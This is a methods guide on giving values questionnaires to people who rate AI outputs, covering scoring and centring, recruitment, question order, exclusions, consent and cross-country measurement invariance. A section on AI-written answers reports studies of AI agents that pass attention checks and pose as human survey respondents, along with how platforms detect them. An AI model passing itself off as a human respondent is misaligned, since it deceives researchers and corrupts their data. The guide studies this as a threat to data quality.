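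The PVQ-21 has only two statements for each value, except universalism, which has three. One tradition statement is about following customs and the other is about being modest. Across the 29 countries, alpha for tradition was .40, so the two answers correlated at only about .25. With a standard deviation of 1.03, this gives one person's tradition score a 95% margin of error of about ±1.6 on a six-point scale, compared with ±0.67 on a five-point scale for purity on the MFQ-2. GESIS argues that the alphas are low because Schwartz chose varied statements to cover each value's full meaning, and that the scores relate to age, education and religiosity much as the theory predicts. This is a fair defence of averages over thousands of people, but an individual rater's tradition score is still too imprecise to use.

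The Twenty Item Values Inventory (TwIVI) and the Ten Item Values Inventory (TIVI) are even shorter, with two statements and one statement, respectively, for each of the ten values. With one statement per value, a misread word can change the whole score, and researchers can't calculate alpha. The European Social Survey, which used the PVQ-21 from 2002, switched to a new scale of 20 one-sentence statements in its 2025–26 round. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025), in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, explain that the old version had separate forms for men and women, while all the new descriptions begin "It is important to this person". Researchers can score the new scale for either ten or 19 values, but with 19-value scoring, 18 of the values depend on a single statement each. Scores from the new scale are not directly comparable with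 those from the PVQ-21.

For most rater pools, the PVQ-RR is the best choice if the raters can spare eight minutes. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of the groups. The SVS is a poor fit because raters normally work online, where Schwartz considers it problematic because respondents have to read through a list of terms before rating any of them. The PVQ-21 is mainly useful for comparing raters with the public in the first 11 rounds of the European Social Survey, and the scale that replaces it can be used the same way for later rounds.

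If raters have time for only 20 statements, reporting the four higher-order values is safer than reporting all ten values, because each score then draws on at least four answers. Higher-order scores are reliable when the questionnaire is long enough. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* (2025), a Polish study that used the PVQ-RR, found alphas from .81 to .90 for these scores.

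### From answers to centred scores

In the European Social Survey's data, 1 stands for "very much like me" and 6 for "not like me at all", so the scorer first reverses the scale by subtracting every answer from 7. The raw score for a value is then the average of the answers to its statements. Many researchers then centre the scores by subtracting the person's average answer across all the statements from each raw score.

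Here are the raw scores of Ana and Ben for two of the ten values.

| Rater | Raw benevolence | Raw power | Personal mean | Centred benevolence | Centred power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5.3 | 3.3 | 4.6 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Ben | 4.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 | +0.7 | −1.3 |

Ana's raw scores are 0.6 higher than Ben's on both values, but her personal mean is also 0.6 higher, so their centred scores are the same. Both raters put benevolence somewhat above their average and power well below it. A positive centred score means that a value matters more to a person than their other values do on average, not that it matters more to them than to other people. If the scorer forgot to reverse the scale, the signs would flip, and both raters would seem to value power over benevolence.

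The limits of centred scores also vary between raters. No raw score can exceed 6, so Ben could reach at most +2.0 on any value and Ana +1.4. A rater with a personal mean of 5.6 could not get above +0.4, even on her most important value. Some researchers also divide by the person's standard deviation to even out such differences, but this would turn small chance variations into large scores for someone who gave nearly the same answer throughout.

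### Is the personal mean noise?

Whether Ana and Ben have the same values depends on what the 0.6 represents. In 2003, Schwartz called it "critical to correct for individual differences in use of the response scale", because people's behaviour and attitudes follow from trade-offs between values. If Ana can spend a free evening either helping a friend move house or impressing her boss, it matters how far she puts benevolence above power, and high ratings for both don't show which she would choose. On this view, the 0.6 probably reflects Ana's habit of choosing higher numbers, and subtracting it makes the comparison with Ben fairer.

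Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, adds that the case for centring depends on how values are defined. If ranking is part of what a value is, a raw score does not measure a value, because it ignores the person's other goals. Rudnev also ran a simulation to compare scores with their true values. Centring made scores more accurate when the data contained a common factor, meaning an influence that pushes all of a person's answers up or down together, except when the values themselves were consistently and positively correlated. In that case, a high personal mean partly reflects real values, and centring removes that information. Rudnev concludes that both centring and not centring can bias results, and that no general advice is possible.

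Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, analysed the same 54,673 people as GESIS and found that 98% of the correlations between raw value scores were positive. People who care about one value may tend to care about the others, but a habit of agreeing with everything would also produce positive correlations, so real data don't easily show which explanation applies.

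Borg and Bardi argue that the personal mean can be meaningful in itself, as a measure of what they call value-guidedness. Someone who rates every value low may not be guided much by values, while someone with a high mean should have a stronger sense of purpose. The personal mean correlated with having a sense of direction in life (.22), optimism (.21) and feeling positive about oneself (.24). It correlated more weakly with specific attitudes and habits, namely religiosity (.11) and meeting friends often (.09).

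These results are weaker evidence than they look. Respondents reported their optimism and self-regard by agreeing or disagreeing with statements, so people who agree with everything would score high on both sides of the correlation. The sense-of-direction question used a scale from "not at all" to "completely", but a preference for the favourable end of a scale could still have raised both answers. Even if the whole correlation is real, a correlation of .24 explains less than 6% of the variance. Borg and Bardi leave open whether researchers should centre scores.

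Their comparison does show how much the choice between raw and centred scores can matter. The correlation between self-direction and a sense of direction in life fell from .23 with raw scores to .11 with centred ones. The correlation between tradition and good health went from −.10 to −.22. The centred figure means that people in poorer health tend to rate tradition higher relative to their other values. It doesn't mean that attachment to tradition is twice as bad a sign for health as the raw figure suggests, because part of the change comes from those other values, several of which correlate with better health. The correlation between tradition and religiosity hardly changed (.33 raw, .30 centred). A finding about raters is more trustworthy if it holds with both kinds of score.

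### Why ten centred scores don't fit in one regression

Suppose a questionnaire has the same number of statements for each of ten values, as the TwIVI does. Call the raw scores x₁ to x₁₀ and the personal mean m. Since m is the average of the ten raw scores, they add up to 10m, and the centred scores add up to

(x₁ − m) + (x₂ − m) + … + (x₁₀ − m) = 10m − 10m = 0

Anyone who knows nine of a person's centred scores can therefore work out the tenth. This causes trouble in a regression that predicts ratings from all ten:

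predicted rating = a + b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + … + b₁₀c₁₀

Here c₁ to c₁₀ are the centred scores and b₁ to b₁₀ are the weights the regression must estimate. Adding 5 to every weight changes the prediction by 5 × (c₁ + … + c₁₀), which is 0 because the centred scores sum to 0. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore fit equally well, however much data there is. Statistical software either stops or drops one of the values. If it drops one, each remaining weight shows only how that value differs from the dropped one, so dropping power gives different weights from dropping tradition.

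The PVQ-21 has the same problem, although its centred scores don't add up to exactly zero. It measures universalism with three statements and every other value with two, so the scores sum to zero when each is weighted by its number of statements. Factor analysis fails for a related reason. Gómez and Carvajal (2012), in *Factor analysis of ipsative data*, explain that classical procedures can't handle such data because the covariance matrix, the table of how the scores vary together, is singular. This means it has no inverse, which those procedures need.

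The published instructions recommend different scores for different purposes. For the PVQ-21, GESIS recommends centred scores for comparing people or groups and for correlating a value with something else. It recommends raw scores for estimating reliability, for factor analysis, and for regressions with several values as predictors. Schwartz's manual for the PVQ-RR, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), specifies which analyses need centring. For the two short inventories, the University of Texas at Austin's *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* allows either centred scores or raw scores with each person's mean as a control variable.

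*Computing Personal Values Scores* (Corbelli, 2024) describes an R package that scores most versions of the questionnaire and centres the scores by default. A researcher who puts all ten default scores into a regression will run into the zero-sum problem without having chosen to centre them.

Regressions on raw scores only partly correct for differences in how people use the scale, although GESIS justifies using raw scores by saying that the analysis itself makes this correction. If each value has the same number of statements, ten raw scores contain exactly the same information as nine centred scores plus the personal mean. If Ana's habit of choosing high numbers affects her ratings as well as her questionnaire answers, the regression will therefore count that habit towards the variance that values explain. Researchers can see how much it contributes by entering nine centred scores first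 and then adding the personal mean. The choice of which value to leave out doesn't affect the explained variance. Any increase at the second step comes from the mean, and researchers can report it separately whether they interpret it as response style or value-guidedness.

### Raters who agree with everything

Acquiescence, or agreement bias, is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Balanced questionnaires counter it with reversed statements, but the PVQs, like the MFQ-2, have none. Someone who answers 6 to every PVQ description gets a raw score of 6 on every value, including opposites such as power and universalism. Centring reduces all these scores to zero, as it does for someone who answers 3 throughout. This removes the misleadingly high scores, but it can't show which values these people prioritise.

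Agreement bias can create a false correlation between raters' values and their judgements of AI outputs, because the two are often measured on similar scales. Suppose that a habit of picking high numbers accounts for 20% of the variance in every raw value score and 20% of the variance in raters' average offensiveness ratings, and that nothing else connects the two. Each of the ten values would then correlate with the ratings at .20. In a sample of 1,000 raters, all ten correlations would be highly significant, and a researcher who tested only tradition could wrongly conclude that traditional people are more easily offended. Centring the value scores would bring the correlations down to about zero.

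If some raters favour high numbers on every scale, their value scores can correlate with their offensiveness ratings for that reason alone. A researcher who looks at all ten values has a good chance of noticing this, because the correlations would be equally positive all the way round the circle instead of rising and falling. However, people who care strongly about everything might produce the same pattern if they are also quicker to take offence. Ratings of harmless responses can help to tell these explanations apart, because raters who favour high numbers should also give higher offensiveness ratings to a plain weather forecast, while people with strong values have no reason to.

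Researchers usually score the MFQ-2 without centring, so agreement bias stays in all six foundation scores. Ana's purity score was 3.67 and Ben's was 2.83. If Ana's average over all 36 statements is 3.40 and Ben's is 2.50, subtracting those averages gives centred purity scores of +0.27 and +0.33, and the gap between them almost disappears. The respondents in Türkiye who scored high on all six foundations or low on all six might also look much more alike if their scores were centred.

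Routinely centring the MFQ-2 would still be a mistake. Schwartz defines values by their relative importance, but moral foundations theory does not define foundations that way. A person can be deeply concerned about care, loyalty and purity at once, and the theory treats the tendency of American conservatives to endorse all the foundations as a finding about their morality. Centring would remove part of that tendency from the scores. It is better to keep the raw foundation scores and add the personal mean as a control variable in a second analysis. If purity no longer predicts offensiveness ratings in that analysis, possible reasons include agreement bias and the general strength of a person's moral concern.

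This difference in scoring makes it hard to compare the two questionnaires fairly. If a study correlates offensiveness ratings with raw MFQ-2 scores and centred PVQ scores, only the MFQ-2 scores still reflect each rater's tendency to choose high or low numbers. That tendency can also affect the offensiveness ratings, so it alone could make the MFQ-2 seem the better predictor.

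## Giving a values questionnaire to raters

After choosing a questionnaire, researchers must decide who will answer it, when, in which language and on what terms. Some of these choices can change the questionnaire scores, and some can also change the ratings of AI outputs.

### Whom to recruit

Raters drawn from whoever signs up for crowdwork can lean heavily to one side politically. For *COBRA Frames* (2023), a study of offensive statements, 300 people in the United States and Canada took a qualification test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Of the 109 who passed, 64 called themselves liberal (59%), 21 conservative (19%) and 24 neutral. In Gallup's polls of American adults from around that time, about a quarter called themselves liberal and over a third conservative. The comparison is rough because the pool included Canadians, but it had too few conservatives to represent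 the American public.

Giving each conservative's ratings more weight would correct the balance, but 21 people would still be a small sample. If their purity scores varied as much as those of the MFQ-2's respondents in 19 countries, sampling alone would give their average a 95% margin of error of ±0.35.

Quotas can prevent such gaps, if researchers manage to fill them. For *D3CODE*, a study of raters in 21 countries, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) wanted at least 500 people from each of eight regions, with neither men nor women above 60%, no more than 60% aged 18 to 30, and at least 15% aged 50 or over. They added the last quota because older people do less crowdwork, although technology affects them just as much. Even so, only 13% of the raters in Latin America and 10% in sub-Saharan Africa were 50 or over. Regional quotas can also hide an unusual age mix within one country. More than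 two thirds of the Chinese raters were between 30 and 50, compared with less than half in every other country. Chinese raters also gave unusually low offensiveness ratings, and Davani and colleagues acknowledge that the make-up of the pool may partly explain this.

Age and gender quotas don't guarantee a normal mix of values, so some researchers recruit using other criteria. *Personas with Attitudes* (2024) describes a study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, who recruited 641 workers to be diverse in race, gender and politics and had them all rate the same 12 posts. This is a good design for linking beliefs to ratings, but 12 posts can't cover many kinds of offence. For *ModelCitizens* (2025), researchers recruited 828 people, taking into account the groups that the posts attacked, so that they could compare members of a group with outsiders. This approach suits a study of harm to particular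 groups better than one of public opinion. A pool meant to represent a whole country also needs quotas for politics and religion, because both are more closely related to values than age is.

### Before the ratings, after them or on another day

The order of questions can greatly change people's answers. Stark et al. describe a 1948 American experiment in which 37% of people would let Communist reporters into the country, compared with 73% of those who had first been asked whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. However, few statements in a values questionnaire are as closely tied to a rating as those two questions are to each other.

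No experiment seems to have randomly assigned raters to answer a values questionnaire before or after their ratings. *How Moral Beliefs Influence Collective Violence* (Nussio, 2023) provides the closest evidence, from a survey of 2,183 people in Mexico City used to study lynching. Interviewers described a crowd punishing a thief who had robbed a woman at knifepoint, and asked respondents whether they would join in. Half of the respondents answered 38 moral questions, mostly from the MFQ-1, just before this, and the other half answered them afterwards. Those who answered the moral questions first were less willing to take part (an average of 2.15 on a four-point scale, against 2.42) and more likely to express compassion for the thief (20.6% against 13.7%). The answers to the moral questions did not depend on the order.

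The effect on raters may well be smaller, because rating a rude chatbot response is much milder than joining a mob, and some of the 38 questions were about killing and torture. American studies of prejudice found little effect of this kind. d'Urso, Bonilla and Bogdanowicz (2025), in *Where to place sensitive questions?*, analysed four studies that put questions about racism, sexism or resentment of Muslims before an experiment, after it or in a separate survey. The placement changed neither the answers to those questions nor the average outcome of the experiments. It sometimes changed how prejudice and outcome were related, but not in a consistent direction, and the change was rarely large enough to alter a study's conclusion. Albertson and Jessee (2023), in *Moderator Placement in Survey Experiments*, also found little effect when they moved questions about racial resentment.

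The layout of a task can affect ratings. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which raters labelled 40.0% of tweets as offensive when they judged hate speech and offensiveness on one screen, but 33.8% in one of the versions that varied the order of the two questions. Order may affect vague questions the most. Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018) found in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* that changing the order of two moral judgments shifted people's views on punishment but not on wrongness. They suspect that the question about punishment was more ambiguous.

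Collecting the ratings before the questionnaire is therefore safer if they will train or test an AI system. Giving the questionnaire first could change every label in the dataset, whereas Nussio found no sign of influence in the other direction. Davani and colleagues put the MFQ-2 after the ratings. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) also collected ratings first. Its 109 raters labelled sexist tweets, then answered questionnaires on morality and sexism in random order, and gave their demographic details last.

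Raters who take the questionnaire right after labeling are tired and have dozens of insults fresh in their minds. Someone who has just rated a string of swear words as extremely offensive may feel obliged to agree that foul language upsets her, which would artificially strengthen the link between purity scores and ratings. Giving the questionnaire on another day avoids most of this and stops one bad mood from affecting both sets of answers. But some raters won't come back, which shrinks the sample, and those who drop out may differ from the rest in conscientiousness or free time.

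For research on the link between raters' values and their ratings, it is best to randomise whether raters answer the questionnaire before or after the rating task, so that researchers can compare the link in the two halves of the sample. *Survey Design, Order Effects, and Causal Mediation Analysis* (2021) recommends randomising in most studies that ask whether one variable explains the effect of another, because question order can change the conclusion. Davani and colleagues asked whether moral concerns explain regional differences in ratings, but all their raters answered the MFQ-2 last, so nobody can check whether the order mattered.

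### Language, length and the right to skip

Davani and colleagues ran their study in English and accepted only people who said they could read and write it well. This kept the wording the same in every country and resembled ordinary rating work, which is often in English. The language requirement also excluded most people in countries such as Brazil and Vietnam, and the participants from those countries were probably better educated than average.

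Self-reported fluency is a weak safeguard too. Raters could click "I do not understand this message". Those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so for about 6% of the comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the group made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. Vietnamese raters are unlikely to have understood English comments better than Americans did. They may have been more reluctant to admit confusion, in which case some of their ratings are guesses.

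If the real rating task is in English, a sensible compromise is to keep the rated items in English but offer the questionnaire in each rater's first language. Raters then don't have to puzzle over words such as "chastity", although translation can make scores harder to compare between countries.

Using a longer questionnaire adds little expense. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports a pay rate of about $12 an hour for people recruited through the research site Prolific. At that rate, eight minutes for the PVQ-RR cost $1.60 per rater. A questionnaire of 20 statements might save a dollar but would lose much of the reliability. Raters need to fill in the PVQ-RR only once, even if they rate thousands of items, and researchers can split it between two sessions if they are worried about tiredness.

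Requiring answers gives a complete dataset, but a person who doesn't want to reveal her views on virginity may click the middle of the scale. This looks like a real answer, so it's harder to detect than a skipped statement. If Ana skipped the purity statement about a fetish, her score would be the average of her other five answers, 3.80 instead of 3.67, which is well within the margin of error. A fair rule is to calculate a foundation's score if the person answered at least five of its six statements. Researchers who centre scores should check that skipping hasn't distorted each person's mean. Offering "prefer not to answer" and showing one reminder about blank answers should prevent most accidental gaps without forcing anyone to answer.

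### Careless answers

Davani and colleagues hid five harmless comments, such as "Ditto to everything said here," among the 40 that each person rated. They removed anyone who rated any of the five as offensive, finished too quickly or too slowly, or gave similar answers throughout.

A one-strike rule excludes more careful raters than one might expect. The table shows its effect with five checks, using hypothetical error rates for those raters.

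| Rater | Chance of failing one check | Fails at least one of five | Fails at least two of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, reading a first language | 2% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Careful, reading a second language | 5% | 23% | 2% |
| Picks points on a five-point scale at random | 80% | Over 99.9% | 99% |
| Always picks "not offensive at all" | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Removing people after one failed check would exclude almost a quarter of this study's careful second-language readers. Allowing one failed check would keep nearly all of them and still exclude 99% of those who answer at random. Neither rule would exclude someone who always clicks "not offensive at all", because that is the right answer to every check. Researchers need checks with different right answers, or a separate search for raters who give the same answer every time.

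Giving the same answer to every item suggests careless answering but doesn't prove it. A tolerant person may sincerely find nothing offensive in 40 comments, and someone who cares about everything may answer 4 to all 36 statements of the MFQ-2. Identical answers are harder to explain as sincere on the PVQ, because it includes opposite goals. Very fast completion is good evidence of carelessness, since hardly anyone can read and answer 36 statements in under a minute. Slow completion is much weaker evidence, because older people, second-language readers and people who were interrupted may also take longer.

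Researchers can also check whether raters agree with contradictory statements, but these checks may work differently from country to country. An early set of statements for the MFQ-2 included the claim that there is nothing sacred about the human body. Atari and colleagues found that agreement with it correlated at −.29 with MFQ-1 purity in the American sample, as one would expect, but at .06 in the Indian sample. A check that flagged raters as careless for agreeing with both this statement and its opposite would probably flag far more Indians than Americans. Some of those flagged might be careless, but others might have trouble with negative wording or tend to agree with whatever statement they are given.

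Exclusions can therefore change the values represented in a sample even when its age and gender quotas are still met. The raters who agreed most with all six foundations in Davani and colleagues' study came mainly from the Arab countries, sub-Saharan Africa, and India and Singapore. If some of them tend to choose high numbers whatever the question, they are also more likely to rate a harmless comment as slightly offensive and be excluded for it. The paper doesn't report failure rates by country, so readers can't tell whether this happened. Researchers can check for this by comparing the questionnaire scores of excluded and retained raters, and by running the main analysis with and without the excluded raters.

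### Answers written by AI

Attention checks can't reliably detect a capable AI system. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks. It also answered psychological scales consistently, even when statements were reversed. On a scale measuring how much people enjoy thinking, its answers had an alpha of .99. AI-generated answers could therefore make a questionnaire look more reliable than it is.

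Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping up an account on a site that verifies identities and tracks behaviour. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, studied 250 respondents and found no AI agents filling in surveys on their own, but the share of people using AI to help with their answers ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Countermeasures reduced this use but didn't necessarily improve the data.

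Other findings also vary by site and task. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports obvious AI text in up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory, including the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". By contrast, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) concludes what its title says. Researchers interviewed by the Association for Psychological Science for *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* consider careless people a bigger problem than bots.

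Much of this evidence concerns written answers, whereas values questionnaires have tick boxes. Raters are less tempted to ask a chatbot about each item because clicking is faster, but if an agent fills in the whole questionnaire, there is no text to inspect. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that text detectors did little better than chance against agents imitating a whole respondent, though the agents still left traces in their behaviour.

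Recruitment sites can use such traces. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's checker flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of 124 completed by people. With only 124 human surveys, the true rate of false alarms could still be about 2%. *Generative Gap Filling* cites another test, in which 98% of Prolific respondents but only 17% of AI agents passed a video check, though newer agents may do better.

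Even a small share of AI answers can distort research on values. Suppose 900 raters show no correlation between care scores and offensiveness ratings, and AI agents fill in everything for another 100 accounts. If the agents' answers average one standard deviation higher on both measures, with the same spread as people's, the whole sample will show a correlation of about .08, which is statistically significant with 1,000 accounts. In a study of AI outputs, the researchers would also be mistaking a chatbot's judgments of chatbots for human opinion.

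### Consent and privacy

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception applies. The same rule covers data on ethnic origin, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. For a values questionnaire, the main exceptions are explicit consent and laws that allow scientific research with safeguards.

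A question about a rater's religion or party clearly falls under Article 9. The regulation doesn't mention moral foundations or basic values, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can be protected if they reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. In that case, the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. An MFQ-2 purity score reveals a good deal about how religious someone is, much more than a PVQ tradition score does. Nobody can be sure which scores a court would consider protected, so it is safest to treat all of them as protected.

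Consent must also be freely given, which is difficult when the person asking controls the pay. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that people who post tasks on crowdwork sites can reject work and refuse to pay for it. A rater who fears this is unlikely to decline a questionnaire. Researchers should therefore ask for consent to the questionnaire separately and pay for the ratings whether or not the rater agrees.

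Linking moral profiles to ratings creates risks beyond those of either alone. A published dataset might show that a man in a strictly religious country scores very low on purity and rates jokes about a prophet as harmless. He could be in danger if his neighbours or the authorities identified him. Removing his name might not be enough. The MFQ-2's 36 statements can be answered in about 10²⁵ ways, so a full set of answers works almost like a fingerprint, and anyone who had his answers from another study could look for a close match. Moral profiles deserve caution similar to that which Davani and colleagues took with sexual orientation and gender. They chose not to collect raters' sexual orientation, and they set no quota for non-binary raters because recording that information is unsafe in many countries.

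The danger to a worker's income is less dramatic but more likely. A company that selects raters by their values could turn Ana away because of her views on chastity, and she might never learn why. If the profile stays attached to her account, it could also affect her chances of getting later jobs. Workers who figured out which answers lead to jobs would soon start giving those answers, and the scores would no longer measure their values.

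Researchers can reduce these risks by replacing account numbers with random ones, giving age in broad bands and publishing the six foundation scores instead of all 36 answers. With only the scores, however, other researchers could not recalculate the purity score excluding the statement about foul language. A reasonable compromise is to release the full answers only to researchers who sign an agreement.

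### What a study should report

- The recruitment site, the dates, the pay and any qualification test
- The quotas, how far the researchers filled them in each country, and how the raters compare with the public in politics and religion
- The exact version of the questionnaire, its language and the source of any translation
- Whether raters answered it before, after or on a different day from their ratings, and how many dropped out in between
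- How long it took, whether raters could skip statements, and how the scores allow for missing answers
- Every rule for excluding people, and whether the researchers set it before seeing the data
- The number of people each rule removed in each country, and the main results with and without them
- What raters were told about using AI, how the researchers looked for it, and what they found
- What raters consented to, who can see their scores, and whether the scores can affect their future work

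## Checking that scores mean the same in different populations

Suppose a company's raters in Portugal average 3.2 on purity and its raters in Vietnam average 3.5. The Vietnamese raters may care more about purity. But they may also find one or two of the statements easier to agree with for unrelated reasons, in which case the 0.3 gap doesn't reliably measure how much the two groups' moral values differ.

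Researchers can treat a gap in scores between two groups as a real difference in the trait only if the questionnaire has measurement invariance, meaning that it relates to the trait in the same way in both groups. Two groups can still score very differently on a questionnaire that meets this condition. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022) cites a review which found that very few comparative studies in sociology and political science check for invariance before comparing groups.

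### The measurement equation

Tests of invariance start from a simple model of how a person answers one statement:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait is the person's level of a value such as concern for purity, in standard deviations above or below the average. The intercept is the expected answer from someone with an average level of the trait. The loading is how many points the expected answer rises when the trait rises by one standard deviation. Error covers everything else, such as a misread word. If the chastity statement has an intercept of 3.0 and a loading of 0.8, and Ana is one standard deviation above average, we would expect her to answer 3.8. She answered 4, so her error is 0.2.

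Intercepts can differ between countries even if the trait doesn't. One purity statement recommends natural medicines over synthetic ones. In a country where herbal remedies are cheap and pharmacies are far away, people may agree with it whatever they think about purity. Suppose its intercept is 0.6 points higher there and everything else is the same. A purity score is the average of six answers, so the country's mean would be 0.6 / 6 = 0.1 points higher with no difference in the trait. That is about an eighth of a standard deviation, but with 1,000 raters in each country it would be statistically significant. Intercept differences can also hide a real gap.

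Differences in loadings distort correlations. Suppose the true correlation between purity and offensiveness ratings is .20 in two countries. In the first, all six statements have a standardized loading of .7. In the second, only three do, and the other three are unrelated to purity. The purity score would correlate with the ratings at .18 in the first country and .14 in the second, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that purity matters less in the second.

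### Three levels of invariance

| Level | What is the same in every group | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which statements belong to which trait | The general structure of the answers |
| Metric | The structure and the loadings | How strongly the trait is related to other things, such as ratings |
| Scalar | The structure, the loadings and the intercepts | Group averages |

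Configural invariance alone doesn't justify comparing any numbers between groups. With metric invariance, researchers can compare regression slopes, such as how much offensiveness ratings rise with purity scores. Correlations are harder to compare because they also depend on how much people in each group vary and how much error their answers contain. Comparing group averages requires scalar invariance.

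To test the three levels, researchers fit a model to all groups at once and add restrictions. The first version lets each group have its own loadings and intercepts, the second forces the loadings to be equal, and the third forces the intercepts to be equal too. Researchers often judge each version by the comparative fit index (CFI), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better the model reproduces the answers than one in which the statements are unrelated. Many accept a model with a CFI of at least .90. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, a restriction fails if it lowers the CFI by more than about .01. Researchers used to rely on a significance test instead, but in large samples it rejects restrictions over even trivial differences.

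A questionnaire can pass all these tests even when the gap between two countries comes entirely from agreement bias. If this bias leads people in one country to choose higher numbers on every statement, all six intercepts rise together. When the loadings are equal, this produces the same answers as a higher level of the trait. For example, if the loadings are all 0.8, an extra 0.3 points on every statement looks like an extra 0.38 standard deviations of purity.

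### The alignment method

Scalar invariance rarely holds exactly across many countries. Asparouhov and Muthén (2014), in *Multiple-Group Factor Analysis Alignment*, introduced a method for estimating comparable averages without it, provided that most loadings and intercepts are nearly equal across groups. "Alignment" here means lining up the loadings and intercepts of different groups and is unrelated to AI alignment.

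The method first fits the model with separate loadings and intercepts for each country, setting the trait's average to 0 and its variance to 1 everywhere. Any real difference in the trait therefore appears as differences in the intercepts and loadings. The method then chooses the country averages and variances that minimise the total difference between countries in loadings and intercepts. It penalises each difference by roughly its square root, so one large difference adds less to the total than several medium ones.

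The natural-medicine example shows why this works. The data could mean that the two countries care equally about purity and one intercept is 0.6 higher in the second, for a penalty of √0.6, or 0.77. They could also mean that the second country cares more about purity, which raises every answer by 0.1. Five intercepts would then have to be 0.1 lower in that country and one 0.5 higher, for a penalty of 5 × √0.1 + √0.5, or 2.29. The software picks the first explanation because its penalty is smaller, and correctly estimates that the countries don't differ in purity.

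The method depends on most statements working the same way across groups. Asparouhov and Muthén warn that if most are biased by the same amount, the method will identify the unbiased ones as faulty. They later suggested, as a rough rule, that the estimated averages are probably trustworthy if no more than 25% of the loadings and intercepts differ between groups. Above that, they recommend running a simulation to check.

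### Results for the MFQ-1

The most damaging test of the MFQ-1 used its 20-statement short form, which students in 27 countries answered in 2012. The researchers split the countries into three sets of nine to adjust the model in one set and test it in the next. In all nine countries of the first set, the five-foundation model produced a correlation above 1 between at least two foundations, which is impossible. The researchers then derived a better model from the answers, but only 10 of the 20 statements in it were most strongly linked to the intended foundation.

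This new model ran without such errors in six countries of the second set, where its CFI was already low at .870. The CFI fell to .819 when loadings were held equal across countries and to .621 when intercepts were too, and both drops were far larger than the usual limit. An adjusted version ran in only three countries of the third set. The short form, the fixed order of the statements or the modest samples (at most 411 people each) could explain the MFQ-1's poor results, although two other questionnaires, about general beliefs and personality, worked much better in data from the same survey.

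Dogruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They also used the short form, with data from 30 societies, and found the five foundations in both Western and non-Western cultures. However, the loadings differed between the two groups, so even this result supports only the lowest level of invariance. Atari and colleagues object to sorting societies into two categories, which can hide differences between, say, Japan and Nigeria.

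An earlier study by Atari, Graham and Dehghani compared Iran with the United States and found that the MFQ-1 failed at all three levels. Some statements were hard to translate, including one about calling acts wrong because they are unnatural. In the American answers, care and fairness formed one cluster and loyalty, authority and purity another, while in the Iranian answers all five foundations were closely related.

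Even within one country, scores aren't always comparable between groups. Davis and colleagues tested each foundation separately among Black and White college students in the United States and found equal loadings but unequal intercepts. An American company could therefore compare how moral concerns relate to ratings among its Black and White raters, but it couldn't use MFQ-1 averages to claim that either group cares more about authority.

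### Results for the MFQ-2

Atari and colleagues tested the MFQ-2 on the same 3,902 people in 19 countries, about 205 per country, whose answers they had used to choose the final 36 statements. Professional translators prepared the questionnaire in local languages, and independent bilingual researchers checked the translations. The six-foundation model had a CFI of .896 across the countries, which they call strong evidence for configural invariance. This is just under the usual .90 threshold, although fitting 36 statements and six foundations at once is a demanding test.

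They then applied the alignment method to each foundation.

| Foundation | Loadings that differed | Intercepts that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0% | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 0% | 11.4% |
| Authority | 0% | 16.7% |
| Equality | 0% | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 0% | 24.6% |
| Purity | 2.6% | 39.5% |

Atari and colleagues conclude that researchers can compare averages for every foundation except purity. Each foundation has 114 intercepts, one for each of its six statements in each of 19 countries. Loyalty passed narrowly, because 28 of its intercepts differed and 29 would have exceeded the limit.

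For purity, 45 intercepts differed. Only ten of these were in Argentina (six) and Chile (four), the countries that Atari and colleagues mainly blame. If the other results stayed the same without those two countries, 35 of the remaining 102 intercepts (34%) would still differ. The statement about the body as a temple was the least consistent, but it also accounts for only ten of the 45 differences.

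Purity can also be judged more leniently. In a published example, Asparouhov and Muthén averaged the percentages for loadings and intercepts before applying the 25% rule. Purity would pass by that method, at 21%. Differences between countries in the trait's average and spread also accounted for 98.9% of the variation in the purity intercepts. Whether purity passes thus depends partly on how the percentages are combined, and its averages are better described as doubtful than as useless.

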